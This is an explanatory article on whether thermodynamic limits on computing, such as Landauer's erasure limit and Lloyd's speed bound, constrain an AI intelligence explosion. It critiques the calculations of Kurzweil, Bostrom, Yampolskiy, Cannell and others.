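# Thermodynamic limits as arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

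## The intelligence explosion and the physical limits on computing

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. This feedback loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is usually called takeoff, which can be fast or slow.

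Computers use energy and give off heat, so physics might limit an intelligence explosion. Some writers argue that it does, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for certain computing steps, which they think would cap an explosion or slow it down. Others argue that the same laws allow machines many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond any that exist. Both groups rely on two results, one by Rolf Landauer about heat and one by Seth Lloyd about speed.

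### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Landauer worked at IBM, where he wanted to know what physics would allow as circuits became faster and more compact. He wrote in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that the step that unavoidably dissipates energy is discarding information. In the 1950s, many people wrongly assumed that every elementary step of a computer had to dissipate about kT of energy. This is the typical energy of thermal jostling, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. John von Neumann had made a claim of this kind in a 1949 lecture, according to *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), a review by Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett.

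Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) argues that a computer must produce heat when it resets a bit using the same operation whatever the bit's value. The paper models a one-bit memory as a particle that can rest in either of two neighbouring dips, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1. If the particle is known to be on the left, one can set the bit to 1 with no net energy by pushing the particle over the hump and recovering the energy while braking it on the way down. If it is known to be on the right, one does nothing. But a computer normally applies the same push whatever the data are, and without friction no single push can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points. If one could, the reversed motion would take a particle at rest on the right sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right under the same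 force. This is impossible in frictionless mechanics, where a starting position and velocity fix the whole path. The reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

How much heat follows from counting states. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic states a system might be in: S = k ln W for W equally likely states. A bit that may hold 0 or 1 has twice as many states open to it as a bit that certainly holds 1, so the reset halves W and lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the entropy of a closed system fall. The missing entropy has to turn up in the surroundings, and at temperature T that means heat of at least

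E = kT ln 2 for each erased bit.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. In *Physical Limits of Computing*, Michael Frank, an engineer who works on low-energy computing, calculates that a 100-watt computer at room temperature can erase no more than 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second.

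The minimum does not depend on how fast the machine runs, and Landauer noted that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach it. It does depend on temperature, but the relevant temperature is that of the place where the heat ends up. Cooling a chip in a warm room therefore saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator that pumps the heat out into the room uses at least as much energy as the cold chip saves.

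Landauer's principle took half a century to confirm experimentally, mainly because it is difficult to work with single particles at such low dissipation. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first test. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account of the set-up, which was close to Landauer's thought experiment and used one microscopic bead in a double well whose shape the experimenters could vary. The average heat released per erasure fell to the Landauer limit only when they erased the bit slowly.

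Some philosophers of physics still dispute Landauer's principle, and Inference published a long critical essay on it in 2019. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003), Bennett takes most seriously the objection that the principle only restates the second law of thermodynamics. He largely agrees, but still thinks the restatement is useful. Being a restatement of the second law makes the limit firmer, since a device that beat it would also break that law.

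### Gates that erase and gates that do not

Computers rarely receive a command to erase information, but they lose it all the time through their logic gates. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, and if the machine keeps no other record, nobody can tell which. AND is therefore an irreversible operation, meaning that one cannot always recover its input from its output. OR and NAND are irreversible too.

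For random inputs the loss is easy to work out. Two bits go into an AND gate and 0.81 bits of information come out, so 1.19 bits disappear, at a minimum cost of 0.82 kT. (Landauer's own worked example loses the same amount. His paper gives the cost as 1.18 kT, apparently a slip between bits and natural units.)

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs. Landauer had considered a similar device but thought it would not help, because a long program would fill the memory with intermediate results, and preparing new zeros before each run would again require erasure.

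Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed how a machine can avoid this limit. The machine runs the program forwards and records, on blank memory, the information it would otherwise have discarded. It then copies the answer onto another blank stretch, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the first stage backwards, which returns the record to blanks and leaves only the input and the answer in memory. Since no step discards information, no step has to dissipate kT ln 2, and this is the principle of reversible computing. Landauer later agreed, and his *Information is physical* (1991) opens by stating that computing has no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

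Reversible computing saves energy but requires more time and, most obviously, more memory. A program of a trillion steps needs a record a trillion entries long. Bennett's remedy is to split the job into segments and clear the record after each, keeping only a snapshot of the working memory. If the program uses a million cells of working memory, splitting it into a thousand segments cuts the temporary storage to about two billion cells, a five-hundredfold reduction. This doubles the running time, which the basic method has already doubled. Some calculations avoid these overheads altogether. Bennett's example is the numerical integration of differential equations.

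Reducing heat also reduces speed in Bennett's physical model, a molecular machine that thermal motion jostles back and forth along the chain of computing steps, with a weak forward push. When the energy given off per step is well below kT, net speed is proportional to that energy, and the heat per step reaches zero only when the machine makes no net progress. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works this way. In a bacterium, it adds about 30 letters a second and gives off about 20 kT per letter. If its raw materials were only 10% above their equilibrium concentration, it would take eleven steps forward for every ten back and give off about 0.1 kT per net step, well under the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT.

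Running slowly also increases the error rate. Errors occur in a fixed proportion of all steps, including backward ones, so a machine that mostly moves back and forth makes more errors per step of net progress. Bennett gives the example of a copier that errs once in 10,000 steps. When it dissipates 0.1 kT per net step, its error rate rises to about one in 1,000, and at 0.0001 kT the copy is nearly worthless. Better hardware can lower the basic error rate. Correcting errors afterward is irreversible, because it maps a faulty state and a correct one onto the same result, so it dissipates at least the energy required by Landauer's principle.

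Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed a design that avoids this slowness, in which hard balls bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors without friction. The design is elegant but probably only a proof of principle, because each collision roughly doubles any misalignment. Bennett estimated that an initial error of one part in 10^15 would spoil the computation after a few dozen collisions.

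Specialists disagree about whether reversible computing can save energy in practice. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked two of them in January 2020. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that reusing the machine requires erasing everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input, which cancels the savings. His claim about stored results is hard to reconcile with Bennett's third stage, which is meant to clear them without erasure. His point about the old input is stronger, but the energy needed to erase it grows with the length of the input, regardless of the number of steps, so it is small for a long computation on a short input.

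Frank takes the other side in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020). He knows of no fundamental limit on how far engineers can improve the trade-off between speed and heat, though he allows that there may be one. He describes the closest hardware of the time as fairly rudimentary. His earlier article left open whether a reversible machine can reuse its parts, keep its signals in step and grow in three dimensions, all at arbitrarily low energy. The question still seems open, because Bennett's argument removes the lower limit on energy per step but does not show that a fast, large and accurate machine can run far below that former limit.

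### Lloyd's bound on speed

Reversible or not, a computer needs time to change its state, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least πħ/2E seconds to pass into a state fully distinguishable from the one before, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved this theorem. Seth Lloyd of MIT applied it to computers in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If every logical operation involves such a change of state, the most that any machine can do is

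2E/πħ operations per second.

Lloyd then treated the entire mass of a one-kilogram computer as energy. E = mc² gives 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and the formula for maximum speed then gives about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, since each one runs proportionally slower.

To use all the memory that physics allows, a machine at this limit would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd's estimate drops to 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers the general bound by three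 orders of magnitude for parallel computing and by nine for serial. Frank makes the more practical correction that only the energy taking part in the computation should count. An electron held one electronvolt above its lowest state could then switch at most about 10^15 times a second. Ray Kurzweil has nonetheless used Lloyd's figures to make a well-known case for enormous future growth.

The energies in the two formulas are easy to confuse. Lloyd's E is the energy the machine contains, which limits its speed but need not be used up. Landauer's kT ln 2 is the least energy the machine must release as heat for each bit it erases, so it limits the number of erasures per joule at any speed. A reversible computer may avoid Landauer's limit but not Lloyd's bound. Consider a one-kilogram computer that draws 100 watts at room temperature and erases one bit at every step. Landauer's limit allows it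 3.5 × 10^22 steps per second and Lloyd's bound 5.4 × 10^50, a difference of 28 orders of magnitude. Two writers who both appeal to physics can therefore reach very different estimates of headroom, the factor by which present performance could grow before it meets a stated limit.

### Ceiling, speed and energy demand

People debating an intelligence explosion often conflate three questions: how high the physical limits on computing are, how fast AI can approach them, and how much energy a given level of intelligence needs.

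Physical law bears most directly on the upper limit of computing, but even that limit depends on assumptions about temperature, power supply and whether the machine erases information. Engineers may never get near it, as Lloyd warns about his own bound.

Neither formula determines how quickly computing will approach its physical limits. Lloyd calls Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Suppose computing can improve by a factor of a million, roughly the gap Frank calculated between the processors of the early 2000s and the Landauer limit. That is about twenty doublings, which would take forty years at one every two years, or less than two years at one a month. Thermodynamics permits both rates, but only the faster one resembles an explosion. A finite limit is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff, and even a very distant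 limit would not cause one.

Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but nobody knows how many erasures it takes to prove a theorem or design a chip. The number depends on the program. For a data centre with a fixed power supply, a program that gets the same result in a tenth of the steps can help as much as chips that are ten times as efficient. AI researchers allow for this by measuring effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. A limit on operations per joule therefore limits intelligence only under some assumption about how many operations intelligence takes.

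## Arguments from physical law alone

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts a vast expansion of machine intelligence by 2045. Its third chapter answers a common objection, that exponential growth always runs into a limit, as it does when a species such as the rabbit multiplies in a new habitat. Kurzweil agrees that computing must reach a limit too, but writes that the physical limit is so high that machines could first become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than present-day civilisation. He puts it between 10^42 and 10^50 calculations per second for a one-kilogram computer.

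### Kurzweil's rock

Kurzweil derives the lower figure from an ordinary rock. A kilogram of matter contains about 10^25 atoms. He estimates that each atom holds about a hundred bits, in properties such as the spins of its particles, and supposes that every bit changes 10^15 times a second, which gives 10^42 changes per second. The rock does nothing useful with these changes because its structure is random, but it also needs no power and gives off no appreciable heat. He argues that if engineers organised the same particles properly, they would have a computer that runs cool and is ten trillion times as powerful as all human brains together.

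The rock is a poor guide to how much heat a computer must give off while running a program. The rock gives off no heat because it is in equilibrium with its surroundings, so its particles change state equally often in both directions. Bennett's molecular computer also gives off no heat at equilibrium, but it then makes no progress through its program.

The figure of 10^42 full changes of state per second is also too high for a solid machine. By Lloyd's formula, that speed requires at least 1.7 × 10^8 joules, or about 100 electronvolts for each of the 10^25 atoms. The bonds that hold a solid together amount to a few electronvolts per atom, so matter computing with this much energy would not stay solid. Lloyd's own figure for ordinary matter, 10^40 changes per second, requires only about one electronvolt per atom.

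If each of 10^42 operations per second erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit would require at least 3 × 10^21 watts, more than ten thousand times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil responds by proposing reversible computing and concludes that computation needs no energy in principle, except for reading out the answer and correcting errors. Reading out the answer takes little energy, since most answers are short compared with the computation that produces them.

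The second is a serious problem for his cool computer. Kurzweil's example is one error in every ten billion operations, which he says would reduce the energy requirement by a factor of ten billion. That is correct, but the one-kilogram machine would still need 3 × 10^11 watts, the output of about 300 large power stations. A kilogram of rock that absorbed this much power would vaporise in less than a tenth of a millisecond. To run on 100 watts, the machine could make no more than one error in about 3 × 10^19 operations, a rate three billion times lower than in his example. Kurzweil asks for designs with "low levels of errors", but he never works out how low. Landauer's principle does not forbid such a rate, but the trade-off between heat and errors in Bennett's model suggests that it would be hard to reach.

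The upper figure, 10^50, is Lloyd's bound. Kurzweil misprints the formula as π times the energy divided by Planck's constant, instead of the equivalent of Lloyd's four times the energy divided by that constant. The error hardly matters, because the misprinted formula gives 4.3 × 10^50 instead of 5.4 × 10^50, and Kurzweil quotes about 5 × 10^50. A bigger weakness is how he gets from 10^42 to 10^50. He admits that Lloyd's machine amounts to a thermonuclear explosion in a one-litre box, but says that vastly intelligent future engineers will find a way from 10^42 to 10^43, then to 10^44, and so on. This argument assumes an intelligence explosion, so it cannot be evidence for one.

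Kurzweil's most concrete example is a mechanical computer designed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It would use tiny sliding rods and fit a trillion processors into a cubic centimetre, performing 10^21 calculations per second. Even if every calculation erased a bit, the Landauer limit would be only about 3 watts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites the same design in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, and notes that the stated size excludes the cooling and power supply. Bostrom also cites an estimate of 10^42 operations per second, but for a computer with the mass of a large planet, at least 10^25 times Kurzweil's kilogram. Nobody has built Drexler's machine, and even this design would be about 18 orders of magnitude slower per kilogram than the organised rock.

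Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on the falling price of computing, not on any of these limits. He extends the trend until a thousand dollars buys 10^26 calculations per second, and assumes that the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on such machines. The machines built in one year would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains. If each calculation erased one bit, the Landauer limit implies that those machines would give off at least 3 × 10^14 watts, around fifteen times the power that humanity now uses from all sources. Kurzweil brings in reversible computing to explain how far growth could eventually go, but his timetable seems to need it by the 2040s.

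### Bostrom's hardware limits and the cosmic endowment

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also claims that there is a great deal of room to improve on the brain, but uses much less physics, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, seven orders of magnitude faster. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while optical signals between processors travel at the speed of light. A computer can also grow much larger than a skull, "up to very high physical limits". The passage does not calculate how much energy this would take.

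In one of Bostrom's examples, a signal has to cross a system and return within ten milliseconds. A biological brain could then be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could fill 6 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. But a solid body can lose heat only through its surface. A sphere of that size at 300 kelvin radiates about 1.6 × 10^15 watts, or 0.003 watts per cubic metre. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and produces several million times as much heat per cubic metre. The electronic system would therefore have to be mostly idle or extraordinarily efficient. At the Landauer limit it could still erase more than 10^35 bits per second, so Bostrom is right that the limits are very high, but they do not rise in proportion to volume.

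The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar claim in *Life 3.0*, which puts the physical limit on computing 33 orders of magnitude beyond the technology of the time. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps billions of times faster. Such speeds may well be possible, but they take more power, because a machine that runs the same irreversible program a million times faster erases bits a million times faster, and the minimum power it needs rises by the same factor.

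Bostrom's chapter on takeoff treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. A physical limit would slow takeoff by raising that resistance, but there is no obvious reason it would do so while still many orders of magnitude away.

Bostrom uses the Landauer limit in a box on the "cosmic endowment", the resources that a spacefaring civilisation could eventually use. He imagines a shell of solar collectors around a star, powering irreversible computers that run close to the limit. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post, gives the Sun's output as 3.83 × 10^26 watts. At 300 kelvin this is enough for about 10^47 operations per second, if each erases one bit. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds and about 10^20 stars are within reach, so the total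 comes to 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the same total and equates it to 10^58 human lives lived as brain emulations, which works out at 10^27 operations per life.

Bostrom regards 10^85 as a minimum, since a civilisation could use reversible computing or wait for the universe to cool. The forum post takes the cold option to its extreme. It sets the computer at the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, 2.7 kelvin, and gets 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second from the Sun alone. The arithmetic is right, but a machine at exactly that temperature could not radiate its heat away, because the sky would return as much as it received. Even at 3 kelvin, a spherical radiator for the Sun's whole output would need a radius of about half a light-year. (The post's author later added that the figure is too low anyway, because machines can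 get round the Landauer limit.)

The cosmic endowment is an estimate of how much computing a mature civilisation could do over about thirty billion years. It would be almost the same whether takeoff lasted a day or a thousand years, so it has no bearing on the speed of an intelligence explosion.

### Does a limit stop self-improvement?

An essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital mainly argues that any superintelligence is subject to the physical limits of computation. Kurzweil and Bostrom would agree. The disagreement is over what those limits imply for recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examines this question in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). He calls the existence of ultimate physical limits "indisputable" and argues that more complex machines need more matter, so the amount of matter in the universe limits how intelligent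 anything can become. But he also says that computers are obviously far from that limit, and he suspects that the limits of software may be a bigger obstacle.

Some of those limits apply only to particular tasks. A program that plays checkers perfectly cannot get any better at checkers, and no program can solve certain mathematical problems, but programs could still improve at many other things. Yampolskiy also cites a more general argument, Matt Mahoney's proof that a program's algorithmic complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds of self-improvement. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the program. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge. However, algorithmic complexity ignores what a program works out by running. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, started with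 the rules of chess and became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. By this measure it had learned almost nothing, because the rules, the learning program and the settings of the run would be enough to reproduce it.

Yampolskiy also suggests that conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual-motion machines, may prevent a system from producing more intelligence. The analogy fails because a perpetual-motion machine is supposed to run without fuel, whereas an AI system uses electricity the whole time it is designing a better AI system. Physics has no conservation law for intelligence, and evolution produced human brains from much simpler ones with energy that came mostly from the Sun.

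Yampolskiy attempts a formal proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program cannot solve a problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This treats anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do. The same reasoning would imply that no student ever learns anything. The proof also ignores speed, since a program's first version might need a thousand years to solve a problem that its tenth version solves in a day. Yampolskiy leaves open whether self-improvement would take seconds or years to reach the physical limits.

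### Equations for a runaway

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask a more exact question: could capability become infinite at a finite date? Suppose that capability, I, grows according to

dI/dt = aI^p.

If p is 1, growth is exponential, which can be very fast, but I is finite at every date. If p is greater than 1, each gain speeds up the next so much that I becomes infinite at a definite time. For example, if p is 2, a is 1 per year and I starts at 1, then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

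Physics comes in through the power supply. A facility with usable power P at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. Jafari and colleagues multiply this by σ, the largest gain in capability per erased bit, and by Φ(I), which represents how much existing capability helps to produce more:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × σP/(kT ln 2).

They prove that if power has a ceiling, capability cannot become infinite in finite time as long as Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. (The exact requirement, called the Osgood condition, is that the integral of 1/Φ up to infinity is itself infinite.)

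The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about Φ. If Φ grows as the square of I, the inequality permits a runaway to infinity on constant power. The paper states this condition openly, but a reader who sees only the claim that "physical limits" rule out a singularity could easily miss it. The inequality also assumes that capability comes only from irreversible operations, so it might not apply to a reversible computer.

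Even where the theorem applies, it allows extremely fast growth, because σ could have almost any value. A 100-megawatt facility at 300 kelvin can erase up to 3.5 × 10^28 bits per second. If Φ equals I, the inequality allows capability to grow 2.7-fold every eleven months when σ is 10^-36, and every 29 seconds when σ is 10^-30. The theorem rules out a singularity in both cases, but the second would be faster than almost any proposed takeoff.

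The framework's preferred scale for capability is also odd because it rules out infinite capability regardless of energy limits. The scale tracks how close a system's errors on a set of benchmarks come to the lowest achievable level, so a system that reaches that level on every task cannot score any higher.

A simpler argument also rules out infinite growth. At least under Lloyd's bound, a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many operations in a finite time, so capability that depends on the number of operations must stay finite too. This is a good argument against a literal mathematical singularity, but not against Good's intelligence explosion, which only requires machines far more intelligent than humans. In the example where I = 1/(1 − t), capability reaches a million times its starting value 32 seconds before the end of the year, so a physical limit at that level would prevent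 only the last 32 seconds of growth. Real progress is unlikely to follow such a neat curve, and slow chip production or a shortage of good ideas might limit it much earlier, but that would have to be shown separately.

### Limits on learning per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set a limit on how much a system can learn about its environment for each joule of heat, which is a narrower measure than capability. A system with finite memory eventually has to erase old information to store anything new. Over repeated cycles, it can therefore learn and retain no more bits per joule than the Landauer limit allows it to erase.

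The limit holds only if the calculation includes the energy needed to prepare blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that if this energy is left out, a reversible circuit could copy information into blank memory while releasing almost no heat. They present the result as a warning against omitting this energy. Wolpert raises the same issue in objecting to reversible computing.

Present systems use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more to train and could compress a test text of a billion tokens by a further 4.5 × 10^8 bits, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure is partly arbitrary, since a test text ten times as long would make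 it ten times as high. A cruder comparison needs no test text. At 16 bits per token, the entire training text comes to about 5 × 10^12 bits, and the Landauer limit for recording it in reused memory is about 1.4 × 10^-8 joules, whereas training the smaller model took roughly 3 × 10^9 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore attribute the diminishing returns of present-day training to algorithms and engineering losses rather than thermodynamics.

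The limit also applies only to what a system learns from its environment. A system can improve by working out the consequences of what it already knows, as AlphaZero did with the rules of chess. This adds no information about the environment in the information-theoretic sense that the proof uses, so the limit does not restrict it. Better algorithms and chip designs may come largely from this kind of work.

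In comments on takeoff that they label speculative, Takahashi and Hayashi write that an AI system can improve itself by using its existing resources more efficiently or by acquiring more of them. They argue that thermodynamics prevents efficiency from improving forever, and that the speed of light makes it harder for a system spread over a large distance to act as a single agent. But they do not think the limit on efficiency rules out rapid gains, and they still regard a fast takeoff confined to a region such as the Earth as a real concern.

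A physical limit implies a date only when combined with a growth rate. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes such a calculation by the astronomers Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams. They extend the present growth of computing and use the Landauer limit to estimate that in about a century computing would need more power than the total that reaches the Earth. The date depends little on the limit itself, because under exponential growth a limit a thousand times higher allows only ten more doublings. The doubling time matters far more, but the calculation has to take it from the past, and an intelligence explosion would change it.

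## Arguments from comparison with the human brain

Nobody knows how many bits an intelligent machine has to erase, so some arguments start from the human brain, a working example of general intelligence that runs on about 20 watts. Some writers argue that the brain wastes nearly all of this power, which would leave room for machines that think far faster. Others argue that it wastes very little, so AI would have little room to improve once it matched the brain. Another argument is that computers are so inefficient that a machine as intelligent as a person would need more electricity than the world can spare.

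### How close the brain is to the Landauer limit

Yudkowsky argued that the brain is energy-inefficient in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He wrote that neurons give off about a million times as much heat per operation at a synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) as the minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature. Hardware that worked at the minimum could perform a million times as many operations for the same heat. Yudkowsky concluded that physics ought to allow a brain to run a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using reversible computing. He repeated the claim in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with a factor of half a million, and attributed the inefficiency to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after each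 signal.

Neuroscientists have found similar gaps. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put a neuron's energy use at 10^7 times the Landauer limit, or more than 10^9 times if inhibition is included. They call this "disturbing" because other evidence suggests that the brain uses energy very economically.

The arithmetic for a single synapse is simple. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives the energy of one synaptic transmission as about 10^-14 joules, which is what a cell gets from roughly 100,000 molecules of its fuel, ATP. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. If a synaptic event amounts to erasing one bit, it therefore uses about 3 million times the minimum. (Sandberg's paper gives the limit as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, apparently because he took the logarithm of 2 to base ten.)

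Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on deep learning, thinks a synapse does much more than erase one bit. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he also explains why the brain's efficiency matters for takeoff. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, an intelligence explosion could quickly improve computers about a million-fold after they matched it. But if the brain is already near the limit, matching it would use up most of the available improvement, and takeoff would be slower.

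Cannell treats a synaptic event as an analog multiplication of the incoming signal's strength by the connection's strength. An analog device represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and that count is noisy, so with N particles it can distinguish only about √N levels. 8-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256², or 65,000, particles (Cannell rounds this to 100,000). At just under 0.1 electronvolts each, 65,000 particles need about 6,000 electronvolts. A synaptic transmission uses about 62,000, only about ten times as much.

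DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous critic, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analog. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers and erase the 16 input bits using 0.32 electronvolts. By that standard, the synapse uses about 200,000 times the minimum energy.

The digital figure favors the machine because it omits the energy used in the intermediate steps. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has roughly 300 logic gates, most of which lose information, so only a reversible circuit could come close to 0.32 electronvolts. The table adds two estimates for an ordinary circuit, one at the Landauer limit and one at the energy Cannell considers necessary for reliable switching.

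| What one synaptic event counts as | Minimum energy (electronvolts) | Factor by which the synapse exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 0.018 | 3 million |
| Digital multiplication, input bits only (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 | 200,000 |
| Digital multiplication, 300 gates at the Landauer limit | 6 | 10,000 |
| Digital multiplication, 300 gates at 1 electronvolt each | 300 | 200 |
| Analog multiplication at 8 bits (Cannell) | 6,000 | 10 |

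Cannell's result is also very sensitive to the assumed precision, since each additional bit quadruples the number of particles. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. At 5 bits, the minimum energy falls to about 100 electronvolts, and the synapse uses more than 600 times that. He prefers 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and because the most precise synapses would dominate the brain's average energy use.

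The figure of 1 electronvolt per gate is also disputed. Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs about fifty times the Landauer energy, because a bit held with only that energy would flip at random almost half the time. DaemonicSigil answers that a machine can use a large energy to hold a bit and recover most of it when erasing the bit, so only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. Wolpert supports this in principle in his interview with Open Philanthropy, where he says that a machine can erase a bit in a thermodynamically reversible way, wasting nothing beyond the minimum. Cannell does not really deny this, but replies that the brain and every conventional chip dissipate all of the energy, and that recovering it is a form of reversible computing.

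### Wires, a concession and a contest

Cannell's other main argument concerns wiring, which fills most of the brain and most of a chip. He pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each copying the bit from the one before and giving off 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. This comes to roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what chips use. For the whole brain, the same model implies 0.1 to 1 watt, within one or two orders of magnitude of the brain's total power.

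DaemonicSigil points out that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell considers both impractical inside a chip, because light has too long a wavelength and superconductors need cooling. That may be right, but DaemonicSigil objects to presenting such engineering claims as thermodynamics, which carries far more authority.

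Other readers made the same complaint, and Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He thought this narrower claim was still enough to argue against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves itself on ordinary hardware. He compared his argument to a calculation that a particular nuclear test will not set the atmosphere on fire, which does not require showing that no future technology could.

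In April 2023 another reader announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky asked in the comments how a synapse could be anywhere near the limit when each signal involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must pump back irreversibly. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that an analog device needs many particles to do this accurately. His reply explains why a synapse built from noisy particles needs so many, but it does not show that a better device would need as many.

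The most damaging criticism was about the wires. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length almost at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from tile to tile and there are no separate bits to erase. A commenter called spxtr tested Cannell's lower bound against a commercial coaxial cable. Over 100 metres, the cable would lose 0.9 watts while carrying up to 160 billion bits per second, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The example shows that the tile model is not a law of physics, but it does not show that the wiring in a chip or a brain could be equally efficient, because a coaxial cable is far too thick for either.

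The organiser announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who had suggested the cable test, each received $150. The prizes rewarded new technical arguments and did not settle who was right. The organiser claimed no expertise, but he had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view, which he had once given a talk on, and he thought the tile model was probably invalid.

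### What counts as computation in a brain

By Sandberg's figures, how close the brain comes to the Landauer limit depends heavily on what one counts as computation. At the limit, 20 watts would allow 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second, or about 8 million for each of the brain's synapses. Applying the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, to every synapse would take about 1.2 million floating-point operations per second for each one. If that detail matters and each operation erases one bit, the brain is within a factor of seven of the limit. However, a study that Sandberg cites found that a simple model network loses only about one bit per neuron for each spike. At that rate, the whole brain would erase about 10^11 bits per second, which requires only 3 × 10^-10 watts at the limit, and its 20 watts would be nearly 70 billion times the minimum.

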